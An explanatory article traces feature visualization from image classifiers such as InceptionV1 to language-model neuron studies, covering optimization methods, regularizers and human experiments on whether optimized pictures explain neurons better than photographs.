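# What carried over from image-model feature visualization to language-model feature interpretability

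## What does it mean to show what a network has learned to detect?

Feature visualization is a family of methods for finding out what the parts of a neural network respond to. A neural network is a program whose behavior comes from a very large set of numbers adjusted during training, so its builders cannot learn from the code why it labels one photograph "Siberian husky" and another "Eskimo dog". Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies the inner workings of such programs, look for inputs that make a chosen part of a network respond strongly and infer from them what that part detects. They developed these methods mainly on networks that classify images. Since about 2021, much of this research has continued on language models, the networks that read and write text.

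### Neurons, activations and gradients

A network consists of layers. The first layer receives the input as a list of numbers, such as the red, green and blue values of every pixel in a color photograph. Each later layer computes new numbers from those of the layer before. A neuron is the unit that computes one of these numbers. Its output on a given input is its activation, and a neuron "fires" when its activation is high.

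The arithmetic inside an image network's neuron is short. As Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, describe it, the neuron forms a weighted sum of the activations in the previous layer and then applies a function that turns any negative result into zero:

a = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Here the x's are the incoming activations, the w's are weights and b is a constant. Training sets the weights and the constant, and after that only the input varies.

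An image network runs each detector at every position in the image, so a curve detector can respond to a curve in the top left corner as well as one in the middle. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) represents a layer's output as a cube of activations, with two axes for the position in the image and a third for the detector, or channel. Each cell of the cube is technically a separate neuron, but researchers often call the whole channel a "neuron" because all of its cells share the same weights.

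Every step from pixels to activation is ordinary arithmetic, so calculus gives the rate at which a neuron's activation would change if one pixel value increased very slightly. The list of these rates, one for each number in the input, is the gradient of the activation with respect to the input. Training also uses gradients, but to change the weights while the input stays fixed. To study a trained network, researchers instead keep the weights fixed and use the gradient to find how the input would have to change to raise the activation.

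A feature is a property of the input that the network represents with a neuron or a group of neurons. Olah and colleagues proposed that features correspond to directions in a layer's activations, that is, to weighted combinations of neurons. A single neuron is the simplest such direction, and early work mostly looked at single neurons.

### InceptionV1

Much of what researchers know about neurons in image networks comes from one network, GoogLeNet, which later papers also call InceptionV1. Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014) introduced the Inception architecture in *Going deeper with convolutions* and entered GoogLeNet, a version of it, in that year's ImageNet competition.

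ImageNet is a large collection of labeled photographs. Its competition supplied about 1.2 million of them for training, and entrants had to classify pictures into 1,000 categories, some very similar, such as husky and Eskimo dog. InceptionV1 takes a color picture of 224 by 224 pixels (150,528 numbers) and passes it through 22 layers with trained weights to produce a probability for each category. It won the competition with the combined predictions of seven networks, whose top five categories omitted the correct one for 6.67% of the pictures. For a single network run once on each picture, the figure was 10.07%.

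Interpretability researchers care about the layers in between. According to Google Research's *Feature Visualization* (2017), the early layers detect edges, and later ones build on these to detect textures, then patterns, then parts of objects. One layer about halfway through, called mixed4a in later papers, has 512 channels in the published design and applies each at 14 by 14 positions, so it produces about 100,000 activations for one photograph. Counting each channel as one neuron, there are about 10,000 neurons in the whole network. That was few enough to study one by one, which the Circuits thread, a series of articles in the online journal *Distill*, set out to do in 2020 and 2021.

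*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* used InceptionV1 partly because its neurons seemed unusually meaningful to a human observer, for reasons not yet understood. InceptionV1 may therefore have been a favorable case, which matters for any attempt to apply the results to other networks.

### Searching a dataset and optimizing an input

The simplest way to find out what a neuron responds to is to search a dataset. A researcher runs the network on a large collection of inputs, records the neuron's activation on each, and looks at the inputs with the highest activations, which are called the neuron's top-activating examples. This method needs no gradient and works with any kind of input that comes in a dataset.

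The alternative is to make an input from scratch. Bau Lab's *Neuron Interpretation*, a university course page, traces this idea to a 2009 paper by Dumitru Erhan and gives it as a formula:

x* = arg max h(θ, x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ

One way to show what a neuron has learned to detect is to keep the trained weights θ fixed and find the input x, among all inputs of a given overall size ρ, that produces the largest activation h. Without a size limit, the search could often raise the activation just by increasing every pixel value. Since it is impossible to try every image, *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) starts from random noise, computes the gradient, moves every pixel a little in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats. The method can target one neuron at one position or a whole channel, and most of the paper's pictures target a channel. Without further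 constraints, the procedure ends in noise that activates the neuron strongly but means nothing to a person, so the published pictures depend on regularizers, which are constraints that keep the image close to natural ones.

Photographs that activate a neuron and pictures optimized to activate it give different kinds of evidence. Some of what a photograph contains only happens to accompany whatever the neuron detects. Olah and colleagues argue that everything in an optimized picture is there because it made the neuron fire more, so the picture establishes a causal link. Photographs show how the neuron behaves on the kind of input the network actually receives, and they can reveal a second, unsuspected stimulus.

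Unit 143 of layer mixed4a in InceptionV1 shows why a researcher would want both optimized pictures and dataset examples. The first picture that Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert optimized for this neuron contained eyes and downward-curving edges, which alone might suggest that it detects the tops of dogs' heads. They then optimized several pictures together, with an added term that rewarded differences between them. Some of the new pictures had no eyes and one had edges that curved upward, so fur texture became the better guess. The ImageNet photographs that activated the neuron broadly confirmed this. One showed a spoon with a color and texture similar to dog fur. The spoon would be hard to interpret by itself, but together with the optimized pictures it is fairly good evidence that the neuron responds to a texture, even when no dog is present.

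### What changes when the input is text

A language model takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next token. A token is a word or a piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary, and tokens don't always match units of meaning. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of "Harvard", which is one token after a space but otherwise splits into "Har" and "vard". "Social security" is two tokens, though together they mean something that neither means alone.

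A network computes with numbers, so a language model first converts each token in the text into a vector called its embedding. It looks up the vector in a table that has one row for each token in the vocabulary (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024, *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*). Each layer then updates the vector at every position in two stages. The attention stage brings in information from earlier positions. The feed-forward stage works on each position separately and contains the units that researchers usually mean by a language model's neurons. Like neurons in image networks, these units compute a weighted sum and pass it through a simple function.

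The model applies the same neurons at every position, so a neuron has one activation for each token. A passage of 64 tokens yields 64 activations of the same neuron, just as a photograph yields 196 activations of one mixed4a channel. Heat maps therefore carry over from images almost unchanged, with each token shaded by the neuron's activation there. But the activation at a token can also depend on everything before it, so the text that made the neuron fire may be earlier in the passage than the shaded token.

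The number of neurons varies widely between models. Pythia-70M, a small research model, has about 12,000, roughly as many as InceptionV1. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* covers all 307,200 neurons of a version of GPT-2, and the largest model that Gurnee and colleagues examined has about 524,000. Going through neurons by hand, as the Circuits contributors did, soon becomes impractical as the number grows.

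Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron in Pythia-70M that responds to French. They started with the property and searched for a matching neuron, using passages in many languages from the proceedings of the European Parliament. They averaged every neuron's activations over each passage and trained a simple classifier to tell French from the other languages using just one neuron. They then recorded the candidate neuron's activation at every token, which showed that it didn't fire only on French nouns, for example. They also set its output to zero and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text. Prediction error rose by 8% on average on French passages and hardly changed on the other languages.

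The French neuron also fires outside French text, on French names and other tokens strongly connected to France. Gurnee and colleagues think the neuron probably responds to one thing, but they call this extremely difficult to prove, because someone would have to define exactly what counts as French and then search billions of tokens for rare exceptions. Researchers still describe single neurons this way. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), for example, lists a neuron in layer 26 of a language model with a description that begins "French connectors or conjunctions".

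All of this evidence about the French neuron came from existing text, so researchers didn't need to generate text by optimization to learn what the neuron does.

### Feature visualization and attribution

People new to the field easily confuse feature visualization with attribution, partly because some papers before 2017 used the name "feature visualization" for attribution. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert noted this usage in 2017 and distinguished the two.

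Feature visualization begins with a unit of the network and asks which inputs activate it. Attribution begins with one particular input and asks which parts of it were responsible for a result. The most common display of attribution is a saliency map, a heat map that marks the pixels that did most to produce the classification of a photograph. One can also attribute a result to neurons inside the network. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* uses a simple estimate for this, in which the contribution of neuron i to an output y is

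aᵢ × ∂y/∂aᵢ

that is, the neuron's activation times the rate at which the output rises as that activation rises. For a photograph of a Labrador retriever, such a calculation can show that a certain channel counted heavily toward the label "Labrador retriever". It cannot show that the channel detects floppy ears. Knowing that takes feature visualization. With the French neuron, likewise, a collection of passages on which it fires is feature visualization, and a calculation of which words in one given sentence made it fire would be attribution.

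Many researchers who work on language models now use "feature visualization" for any display of what a feature responds to. Often they mean a dashboard, a page of real text examples for one feature. The feature is usually a direction in the model's activations, found by a small auxiliary network called a sparse autoencoder. The broad use is understandable, since researchers use both dashboards and the older pictures to find out what a feature detects. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) still uses the term in the narrow sense, for inputs that an optimizer has constructed. A less ambiguous name for the narrow technique is "activation optimization", also called "activation maximization" or "dreaming".

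### The puzzle

Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, whose first articles date from December 2021, cites the *Distill* thread as the inspiration for its attempt to reverse engineer language models. But dreaming, the technique that had made the image work famous, mostly did not carry over. *Fluent dreaming for language models* (Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar, 2024) reported that earlier attempts to apply it to language models had not succeeded. Two years later, Cardoso and colleagues wrote that it was still underexplored in language models and that dataset search was the standard approach. Both papers attribute this to text being discrete, since a word cannot be changed slightly the way a pixel's brightness can.

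## How were readable pictures of InceptionV1's neurons made?

Researchers were already using gradient ascent in 2009 to make images that activate chosen neurons. The hard part was making images that a person could interpret, and most of the method in *Feature Visualization* (2017) deals with that problem.

### From handwritten digits to DeepDream

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) named activation maximization in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*. The method searches over all possible inputs for one that maximizes a unit's activation. They tried it on small networks with three hidden layers, trained on either 28-by-28-pixel handwritten digits or 12-by-12 patches of natural scenes. They had first considered collecting the inputs from a dataset that activate a unit most, but someone would then have to decide how many to keep and work out what they have in common, and perhaps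 only part of each input is responsible for the high activation.

After each gradient step, their procedure rescales the picture to the average norm of the training examples, and it stops when the activation no longer rises much. They tried nine random starting points, and to their surprise most led to roughly the same pattern. Some third-layer patterns from the digit networks looked like rough digits. As a check, they fed each unit's pattern to the other units and found the patterns were mostly specific to the unit they came from.

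The method no longer converged to a single pattern on patches of 20 by 20 pixels, which are far smaller than InceptionV1's inputs. Erhan and colleagues suspected that it had worked earlier only because digits and tiny patches are simple data.

In *Inceptionism*, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) applied the idea to networks that classify photographs. They started with an image of noise and adjusted it to raise the network's score for "banana". This worked poorly until they required the image to have statistics like those of natural images, such as correlations between neighboring pixels. One network's pictures of dumbbells included a muscular arm, perhaps because its training photographs never showed a dumbbell without an arm.

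The post also described a variant that starts from a photograph and strengthens whatever a chosen layer already responds to. A cloud that looks slightly like a bird becomes more like one at each step, until a detailed bird appears. Two weeks later the team released the code as *DeepDream* (2015), the source of the word "dreaming".

Others were trying to make such pictures readable at the same time. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015), for example, introduced several new regularizers because earlier pictures had been hard to recognize. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert wrote in 2017 that notable papers on feature visualization usually had a way to regularize as one of their main points.

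### What to maximize

For a whole channel, the usual target in 2017, the optimizer maximizes the average activation over all positions, according to Lucent's *Native Objectives*, the documentation of a later library with the same objectives:

x* = arg max (1/HW) · Σ a[i, j, c]

Here x is the image, a[i, j, c] is the activation of channel c at row i and column j of the layer, and the sum runs over all H rows and W columns. For a channel in mixed4a, this is an average of 196 activations. Every part of the image is near the center of some of these neurons' fields of view, so the optimizer fills the picture with copies of whatever the channel detects, as *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* (2018) explains. Many of the published pictures therefore look like repeating patterns.

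Other objectives give different pictures:

- **One neuron.** The optimizer maximizes a[i, j, c] at a single position. The result doesn't distinguish the areas that strongly affect the neuron from those that barely matter.
- **A whole layer.** The DeepDream objective is the sum of the squares of all the layer's activations. The gradient of a² is 2a times the gradient of a, so a neuron that already has an activation of 10 counts ten times as much as one with an activation of 1. This produces the feedback loop that turns clouds into birds.
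- **A class.** The last layer computes a score, or logit, for each category, and a function called softmax converts the logits into probabilities. One can maximize either the logit or the probability of, say, "banana".

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert got better pictures by maximizing a category's logit than by maximizing its probability. The standard explanation is that the easiest way to make "banana" more probable is often to lower the scores of all the other categories, which doesn't require the picture to look much like a banana. They also considered that softmax might simply be hard to optimize through. A mathematically equivalent objective that should have been easier to optimize gave no better results than the raw probabilities, so they left the question open.

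The researchers also added objectives together. Combining the objectives for a "black and white" neuron and a "mosaic" neuron produced a black-and-white mosaic. They also optimized for random directions in the layer's activations, and the resulting pictures often seemed interpretable, though less often than those for single neurons.

Whatever the objective, a neuron inside the network outputs zero when the weighted sum of its inputs is negative. Its gradient is then also zero, which gives the optimizer no indication of how to turn the neuron on. The example code for Lucid, the open-source library that the team released with the article, therefore maximizes the weighted sum instead of the output, as Erhan and colleagues had done.

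### Why plain gradient ascent produces noise

Unconstrained optimization produces "high-frequency" noise, meaning that color or brightness changes back and forth over a few pixels. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert found that carefully tuning the step size doesn't prevent the noise. After enough steps, some of what the neuron genuinely detects usually appears too, but the noise dominates. They thought these images were closely related to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a network misclassifies them.

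Part of the cause is how image networks shrink an image as it passes through the layers. A strided convolution applies its detectors only at some positions, such as every second one. If each detector covers a window three pixels wide and neighboring windows start two pixels apart, the pixels along a row alternate between belonging to one window and belonging to two. A pixel's gradient is the sum of the contributions from all the windows that contain it, so every second pixel gets twice as many contributions. In two dimensions the ratio reaches four to one. *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* (Odena, Dumoulin and Olah, 2016) traced the checkerboard patterns in gradients to this uneven overlap, which often compounds over several layers. The optimizer then changes some pixels much more than others for reasons unrelated to what the neuron detects.

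Max pooling adds to the problem because it passes on only the largest activation in each small patch. Slight changes to the smaller activations don't affect the output, so the entire gradient goes to the position with the largest. Odena and colleagues believe that this causes a second, less regular kind of noise.

Strides and pooling probably explain only part of the noise, which *Feature Visualization* describes as not fully understood. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) notes that such patterns appear less often in networks that resist adversarial examples. Researchers can make a network more resistant by training it differently, without rearranging its layers, so the learned weights must matter too.

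### From no constraint to real photographs

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert arranged the remedies on a spectrum from unconstrained optimization, which yields noise, to considering only images that exist in a dataset. Three families of regularizers lie between these ends.

**Frequency penalties** act on the noise directly. The optimizer maximizes

L(x) − λR(x)

where L is the original objective, R measures how noisy the image is and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A common choice for R is total variation, which adds up the differences between neighboring pixels. Blurring the image slightly after each step has a similar effect. Unfortunately, edges also consist of sharp differences between neighboring pixels, so these methods suppress real edges along with the noise. A bilateral filter, which smooths an image but preserves its edges, works slightly better.

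**Transformation robustness** requires the image to keep activating the neuron after small random changes. Before each step, the program slightly shifts, rotates or rescales the image, so in effect it maximizes the average of L(τ(x)) over many random transformations τ. A fur texture still looks like fur after a two-pixel shift, but a noise pattern that depends on the exact positions of the detectors may no longer activate the neuron. Shifting also moves the checkerboard in the gradient to different pixels at each step, so some of it cancels out.

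In the Lucid tutorial, the objective for unit 476 of mixed4a reached 2,420 after 512 steps without transformations, 1,853 with shifts of up to two pixels, and 1,196 with a full set of shifts, scalings and rotations. These are single runs, but they illustrate that a regularized picture is far from the strongest possible stimulus.

**Learned priors** replace such rules of thumb with a second model that has learned what real images look like. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, used a generator, a network that turns a list of numbers into an image. They optimized the numbers instead of the pixels and got pictures that looked almost real. But a viewer can't easily tell which details come from the neuron and which from the generator. If a neuron responds only to fur, a generator trained on photographs of animals may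 add the rest of a dog.

The 2017 pictures rely mainly on the second family. "Feature Visualization" combined random transformations with a change of coordinates, which was probably its largest technical contribution.

### Optimizing waves instead of pixels

Any image can be written as a sum of waves of different frequencies, and the Fourier transform computes how much of each wave the image contains. Low-frequency waves make up the broad areas of light and dark, and high-frequency waves the fine detail. In photographs, neighboring pixels are usually similar, so the low frequencies carry most of the energy.

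Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert let the optimizer adjust the waves instead of the pixels, with each wave scaled so that all frequencies have equal energy. In the notation of Fel and colleagues, the image is

x = F⁻¹(z ⊙ w)

where z is the list of numbers that the optimizer changes, w is a list of fixed scale factors that are larger for low frequencies, ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry, and F⁻¹ turns the waves back into pixels.

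To understand the effect, take a single wave whose amount in the image is c = wz. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to z is w times the gradient with respect to c. A plain gradient step of size η therefore changes z by ηw · ∂L/∂c, and the amount of that wave in the image changes by

Δc = ηw² · ∂L/∂c

In ryanholbrook's *Optimization Visualization* (2021), a short adaptation of Lucid's code, w is roughly one divided by the frequency, so a wave with ten times the frequency changes only a hundredth as much for the same gradient. Adam, the optimizer the team used, adjusts the step for each number according to the recent size of its gradients, which reduces the difference to about a factor of ten. Either way, broad shapes form faster than fine patterns.

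The colors need similar treatment, because a pixel's red, green and blue values tend to rise and fall together. The researchers measured these correlations in the training photographs and switched to uncorrelated color coordinates. In ryanholbrook's version, the first coordinate is close to overall brightness, the second shifts the color between red and blue, and the third shifts it between green and purple. Changing the brightness has by far the largest effect, as is typical of real photographs.

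Changing the coordinates in this way is called preconditioning, a standard technique in numerical optimization. It changes which direction counts as steepest, so the optimizer takes a different path. With a neural network, the objective has very many local maxima, and the choice of coordinates affects which one the optimizer is likely to reach. Each image still has the same score, and the optimizer can still produce any image, including a noisy one.

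The team couldn't determine whether preconditioning only speeds up the search or also acts as a hidden regularizer. Plain gradient ascent keeps improving as the number of steps grows exponentially, which suggests that it is just very slow. On the other hand, preconditioning reduces the noise even when all other regularizers are off. In the Lucid tutorial, unit 2 of mixed4a reached an activation of 809 after 512 steps on raw pixels and 1,191 in the new coordinates, so the new coordinates raised the activation in this example, unlike the transformations. This fits the abstract of *Feature Visualization*, which concludes that poor pictures are often due to optimization problems with standard solutions.

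### The complete procedure

Unless the article states otherwise, its pictures come from 2,560 repetitions of these steps, starting from random noise:

1. Convert the current wave and color coordinates into an ordinary image.
2. Pad the image by 16 pixels, to avoid artifacts at the edges.
3. Shift it by up to 16 pixels.
4. Scale it by 0.95, 0.975, 1, 1.025 or 1.05, chosen at random.
5. Rotate it by a random whole number of degrees between −5 and 5.
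6. Shift it again, by up to 8 pixels, and crop off the padding.
7. Run the network, compute the gradient of the objective with respect to the wave and color coordinates, and update them using Adam with a learning rate of 0.05.

The procedure uses only color statistics from the training photographs and needs no adjustment for individual neurons. The team could therefore run it on every channel of InceptionV1, and they published the results as an appendix.

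### Several pictures of one neuron

A single optimized picture can mislead by showing only one kind of input that the neuron responds to. To address this, earlier researchers had either started the optimizer from different photographs, with limited success, or grouped the training images and made a picture for each group. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert instead used their diversity term, which rewards differences between pictures optimized together.

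Their measure of difference comes from style transfer, a technique for repainting a photograph in the style of a painting. For each picture, they compute a table called a Gram matrix from the activations in one layer:

G[i, j] = Σ a[x, y, i] · a[x, y, j]

The sum runs over all positions x, y. The entry for channels i and j is large if both fire strongly in the same places. Since the table doesn't record where those places are, it describes the textures in a picture but not their arrangement. Moving the same patch of fur to another corner therefore doesn't increase the reward.

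The diversity term then compares the tables of every pair of pictures p and q, with each table written out as one long vector g:

C = − Σ (g_p · g_q) / (‖g_p‖ ‖g_q‖), summed over all pairs with p ≠ q

Each fraction is a cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. Because of the minus sign, C increases as the pictures become less alike. The optimizer maximizes C together with the usual objective. For a neuron in layer mixed5a that responds to balls, the Lucid code optimizes four pictures and gives the diversity term a weight of 100. The published pictures of this neuron show several types of ball.

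This method led to the interpretation that unit 143 detects fur texture, although its first picture had suggested the tops of dogs' heads. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert warn that the pressure to make pictures different can introduce unrelated details, such as eyes. Eyes in one of the diverse pictures would be weak evidence that the neuron detects eyes. The pictures without eyes are more informative, because they show that the optimizer could activate the neuron without them. Likewise, the picture with upward-curving edges shows that the neuron doesn't require the downward curve of a dog's head.

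The diversity term can also separate things in unnatural ways. One might want a picture of a soccer ball next to one of a tennis ball, but nothing makes the optimizer divide balls into those types. For some neurons, the diverse pictures have no common theme. Unit 55 of mixed4e, for example, responds to cats, foxes and cars.

### Causes and correlates

The main reason *Feature Visualization* gives for doing all this work, rather than just looking at photographs, is that optimization separates the causes of a neuron's activation from mere correlates. Suppose the photographs that most activate a neuron all show dogs on grass. The neuron might respond to dogs, to grass or only to fur, and you can't tell which from the photographs because they contain all three. When an optimizer starts from noise, grass should appear in the image only if it raises the activation.

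"Cause" here means a cause of the activation in this particular network. Arms only correlate with dumbbells in the real world, but they had become part of the network's representation of a dumbbell. The pictures are useful for finding mistakes like this. A collection of dumbbell photographs would also contain arms, but it wouldn't show whether the arms affected the activation.

Optimization is also more flexible than searching a fixed set of photographs. With it, a researcher can much more easily study how an image would have to change to activate a second neuron as well, or how the image that most strongly activates a neuron changes during training.

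The causal argument is weaker than it first appears. High-frequency noise also causes the neuron to fire, often more strongly than any recognizable image does. Researchers suppress this noise because it doesn't occur in real photographs, so they are using knowledge of natural images to decide which causes to show. Every regularizer relies on such knowledge to some extent. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert acknowledge the trade-off: stronger regularization keeps the images closer to how the network is really used but risks introducing misleading correlations.

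"Feature Visualization" also concedes that dataset examples have a big advantage in diversity. A researcher can see a neuron's whole range by looking at images that activate it strongly, moderately and barely at all. Optimization generally gives one extremely positive example and, if the researcher also minimizes the activation, one very negative example. If a neuron fired strongly for dog fur and moderately for carpets and spoons, the optimized picture alone would not reveal the weaker responses. The article therefore shows photographs next to its optimized pictures.

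### Newer image networks

The 2017 recipe didn't transfer easily even to later image networks. Fel and colleagues reported that it fails on modern architectures such as vision transformers, no matter how many transformations are applied. They used the 2017 coordinates to make ten pictures for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and found far more high-frequency energy than in real photographs. They instead fix the strength of every wave at its average in natural images, so the optimizer can change only the waves' phases, which determine how they line up. Unlike the 2017 coordinates, which can represent any image, this constraint excludes most possible images. The method needs only two kinds of random change, cropping and added noise.

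Researchers still use the older techniques where they work, and the target of the optimization can now be something other than a neuron. *Probing the Probes* (2025) uses the 2017 method to visualize directions that represent concepts such as "boat" and "horse". *SALVE* (2025) applies activation maximization, with a total-variation penalty and random transformations, to features that a sparse autoencoder extracted from an image network.

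Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, have since given the 2017 spectrum a mathematical form. Let p(x) be the probability of an image x among natural images, and s(x) the activation of the feature. They propose to draw images from

q(x) = p(x) · exp(βs(x)) / Z

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. With β = 0, this gives ordinary natural images. As β increases, images that activate the feature more become more likely. Of all the distributions with the same average activation, this one stays closest to natural images, in the sense of having the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from them. By this standard, unconstrained optimization departs too far from natural images, and a dataset search with a fixed cutoff tends to select examples that only just exceed it.

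To draw such images in practice, Zhou and colleagues use a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to estimate what natural images look like. Their pictures are therefore ambiguous in the same way as earlier ones made with learned priors, because a convincing detail may come from the generator rather than the feature.

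## Did optimized pictures explain neurons better than real photographs?

If an optimized picture shows what makes a neuron fire, people who have seen it should be able to predict how the neuron will respond to a new photograph. Researchers refined these pictures for about a decade before anyone measured how well people could do this for neurons inside a network.

### Choosing between two photographs

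In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues showed people two photographs, one that activated a channel of InceptionV1 very strongly and one that activated it very weakly, and asked them to pick the strong one. As a guide, participants saw nine reference images that activated the channel strongly and nine that activated it weakly. The reference images were either pictures made with the 2017 recipe or photographs from ImageNet. Guessing would give the right answer half the time.

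In the first experiment, ten participants were right 82% of the time with optimized pictures and 92% with photographs. Without reference images, they were close to chance. They were also more confident with photographs and gave correct answers almost four seconds faster on average. The result surprised the researchers, who had included the photographs only as a baseline.

The gap was wider in a second experiment with 23 people, whose accuracy was 72% with optimized pictures and 91% with photographs. When participants saw only a single, strongly activating reference image, accuracy fell to about 65% with an optimized picture and 73% with a photograph. People who already knew about image networks did no better than lay people. Using channels that looked especially interpretable in the 2017 appendix did not significantly improve accuracy.

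Photographs may have an unfair advantage here, because participants can match one photograph to another. Borowski and colleagues answer that explanations of this kind are mainly supposed to explain how a network behaves on natural images. That is a good answer if the goal is prediction, but a participant can also choose correctly by relying on something that only correlates with what the neuron detects, such as the grass around a dog.

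Another weakness of the task is that participants can choose by elimination, using the weakly activating reference images to work out what the neuron does *not* respond to. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) measured this on two other networks in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*. They replaced the strongly activating reference images with photographs from the middle of the neuron's range, which reveal almost nothing about what it detects. Guessing would have given 50%, but participants scored 60.0% for one network and 53.6% for the other.

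But elimination can't be the whole reason photographs did better in 2020, because they also beat optimized pictures when participants saw no weakly activating images.

### Covering part of a photograph

Reviewers and audiences of the 2020 study asked whether optimized pictures might still give people a better *causal* understanding. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) therefore had participants predict the effect of an intervention.

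Each trial used two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a channel of InceptionV1. Each copy had a 90 by 90 pixel square covered, in one where this reduced the activation most and in the other where it reduced it least. Participants had to choose the copy that still activated the channel more. If the channel responds to a dog's head and not to the grass, the correct choice should be the copy with the grass covered.

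The study compared five conditions, with 50 crowdworkers in each:

- nine optimized pictures
- nine photographs
- five photographs and four optimized pictures
- nine photographs blurred everywhere except in the most important patch
- no reference images

Accuracy was about 67% with optimized pictures, between 66% and 67% with each of the other kinds of reference image, and 60% with no reference images. Always choosing the copy in which the main object was less covered would have given about 63%. The two lead researchers also took the test and did only slightly better than the crowdworkers.

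This is the most direct test of the claim that optimization separates causes from correlates, and neither optimized pictures nor photographs had an advantage. The photographs' lead in the first task therefore doesn't extend to every kind of prediction.

The test is also rather coarse. The square covers about a sixth of an InceptionV1 input image, enough to hide the eyes, ears and fur of a dog's head at once. Knowing exactly which of these the neuron detects would often not have helped participants. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that the square's fixed size and shape limit how precisely it can cover the part of the image that matters.

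### Other networks and weaker activations

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) repeated the two-photograph task on nine networks, because InceptionV1 might have been an unusual case. The networks ranged in size from InceptionV1, with 6.8 million weights, to one with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. The study covered 767 neurons and collected more than 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed the quality checks.

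None of the networks was easier to interpret than InceptionV1, which was almost ten years old by then. With photographs, people scored about 80% for every network. Optimized pictures helped less, and they tended to be worse for networks that classified images more accurately. They helped substantially more with a network trained to resist adversarial examples, but photographs were still far more helpful.

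The 2026 control experiment by Colin and colleagues casts doubt on some comparisons between these networks. When they subtracted what participants could achieve with uninformative reference images, two of the nine networks changed places in the ranking. This matters less for the comparison between photographs and optimized pictures, which Zimmermann and colleagues made within each network.

For two of the networks, the 2023 study also made the task harder. Participants had to compare less extreme photographs, starting with ones near the 99th percentile of the neuron's activations, instead of the most and least activating ones in the dataset. This small change brought accuracy with optimized pictures close to chance, and accuracy with photographs also fell sharply. The reference images were as extreme as before, so participants had apparently learned what the neuron responds to most but not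 much about the rest of its range.

### A network that shows the wrong pictures

A picture can also be easy to interpret but misleading. In *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues built networks in which this happens.

Their first method adds a small circuit to InceptionV1. It uses an existing unit F, which responds to feathers, and another, D, which responds to donuts. A new classifier E outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for an image that an optimizer is working on. The two are easy to tell apart because optimization starts from noise and never arrives at a realistic photograph. The rest of the circuit amounts to

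B = max(0, D − kE)

C = max(0, F − k(1 − E))

A = B + C

where k is a large number. For a photograph, E is 1, so B is zero and A responds to feathers exactly as F does. During optimization, E is 0, so C is zero and A behaves like D. Anyone who uses the 2017 method to visualize A therefore gets a donut, although on photographs A responds only to feathers.

The researchers could replace D with a detector for any pattern, such as the *Mona Lisa*. Altering every unit in the last layer reduced the network's ImageNet accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

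A second method needs no classifier. It works because optimized pictures usually activate a neuron much more strongly than any photograph does. Geirhos and colleagues added a component that stays inactive until the activation exceeds anything seen on natural images. This made all 512 units in one layer of another network produce nearly the same picture, with no change in accuracy. In 2025, *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, by Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues, showed that one can falsify the pictures without adding parts to the network, and proposed a defense.

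An auditor who receives a network from somebody else therefore can't rely on optimized pictures alone. Most researchers study networks that nobody has tampered with, so Geirhos and colleagues also tested the ordinary InceptionV1. They made a picture for each class and compared the activations it produced in every layer with those produced by photographs. On their scale, 1 means the activations are as similar as those from two photographs of the same class, and 0 means they are as similar as those from photographs of different classes. The pictures scored near 0 in roughly the first two thirds of the layers, and the scores rose only in the last third. In many of the earlier layers, activations for photographs of cats were about as similar to those for pictures optimized for "cat" as to those for photographs of airplanes.

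Geirhos and colleagues conclude that optimized pictures don't explain how the network processes natural images. Their result is strong evidence that the network processes the two differently even when it produces the same output. However, they tested pictures optimized for whole classes and not pictures optimized for neurons in earlier layers, which the Circuits work mostly relied on.

### What the theorems prove

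The same study also examines whether a better optimizer could solve the problem. Let f(x) be a neuron's activation on image x. Suppose a perfect optimizer supplies the images with the highest and lowest activations, along with their values, f_max and f_min. How well can one then predict f(x) for another image?

Always guessing the midpoint between the two values gives an error of at most

(f_max − f_min) / 2

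Geirhos and colleagues proved that for neural networks in general, no method of using the two images guarantees anything better. For any network function f, another function f′ has the same extreme images and values but behaves differently elsewhere, so you can't tell from those images and values which function you have. No method can guarantee a correct answer even to the easier question of whether an activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum. A guarantee is possible only under very strong assumptions, such as that the function is constant or is a straight line in a single variable.

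These worst-case results don't show how often trained neurons behave like f′. People who score 82% on a task where guessing gives 50% are clearly learning something from the pictures. The theorems also assume that someone has only the two extreme images, but a researcher may also have photographs with intermediate activations or know the neuron's weights.

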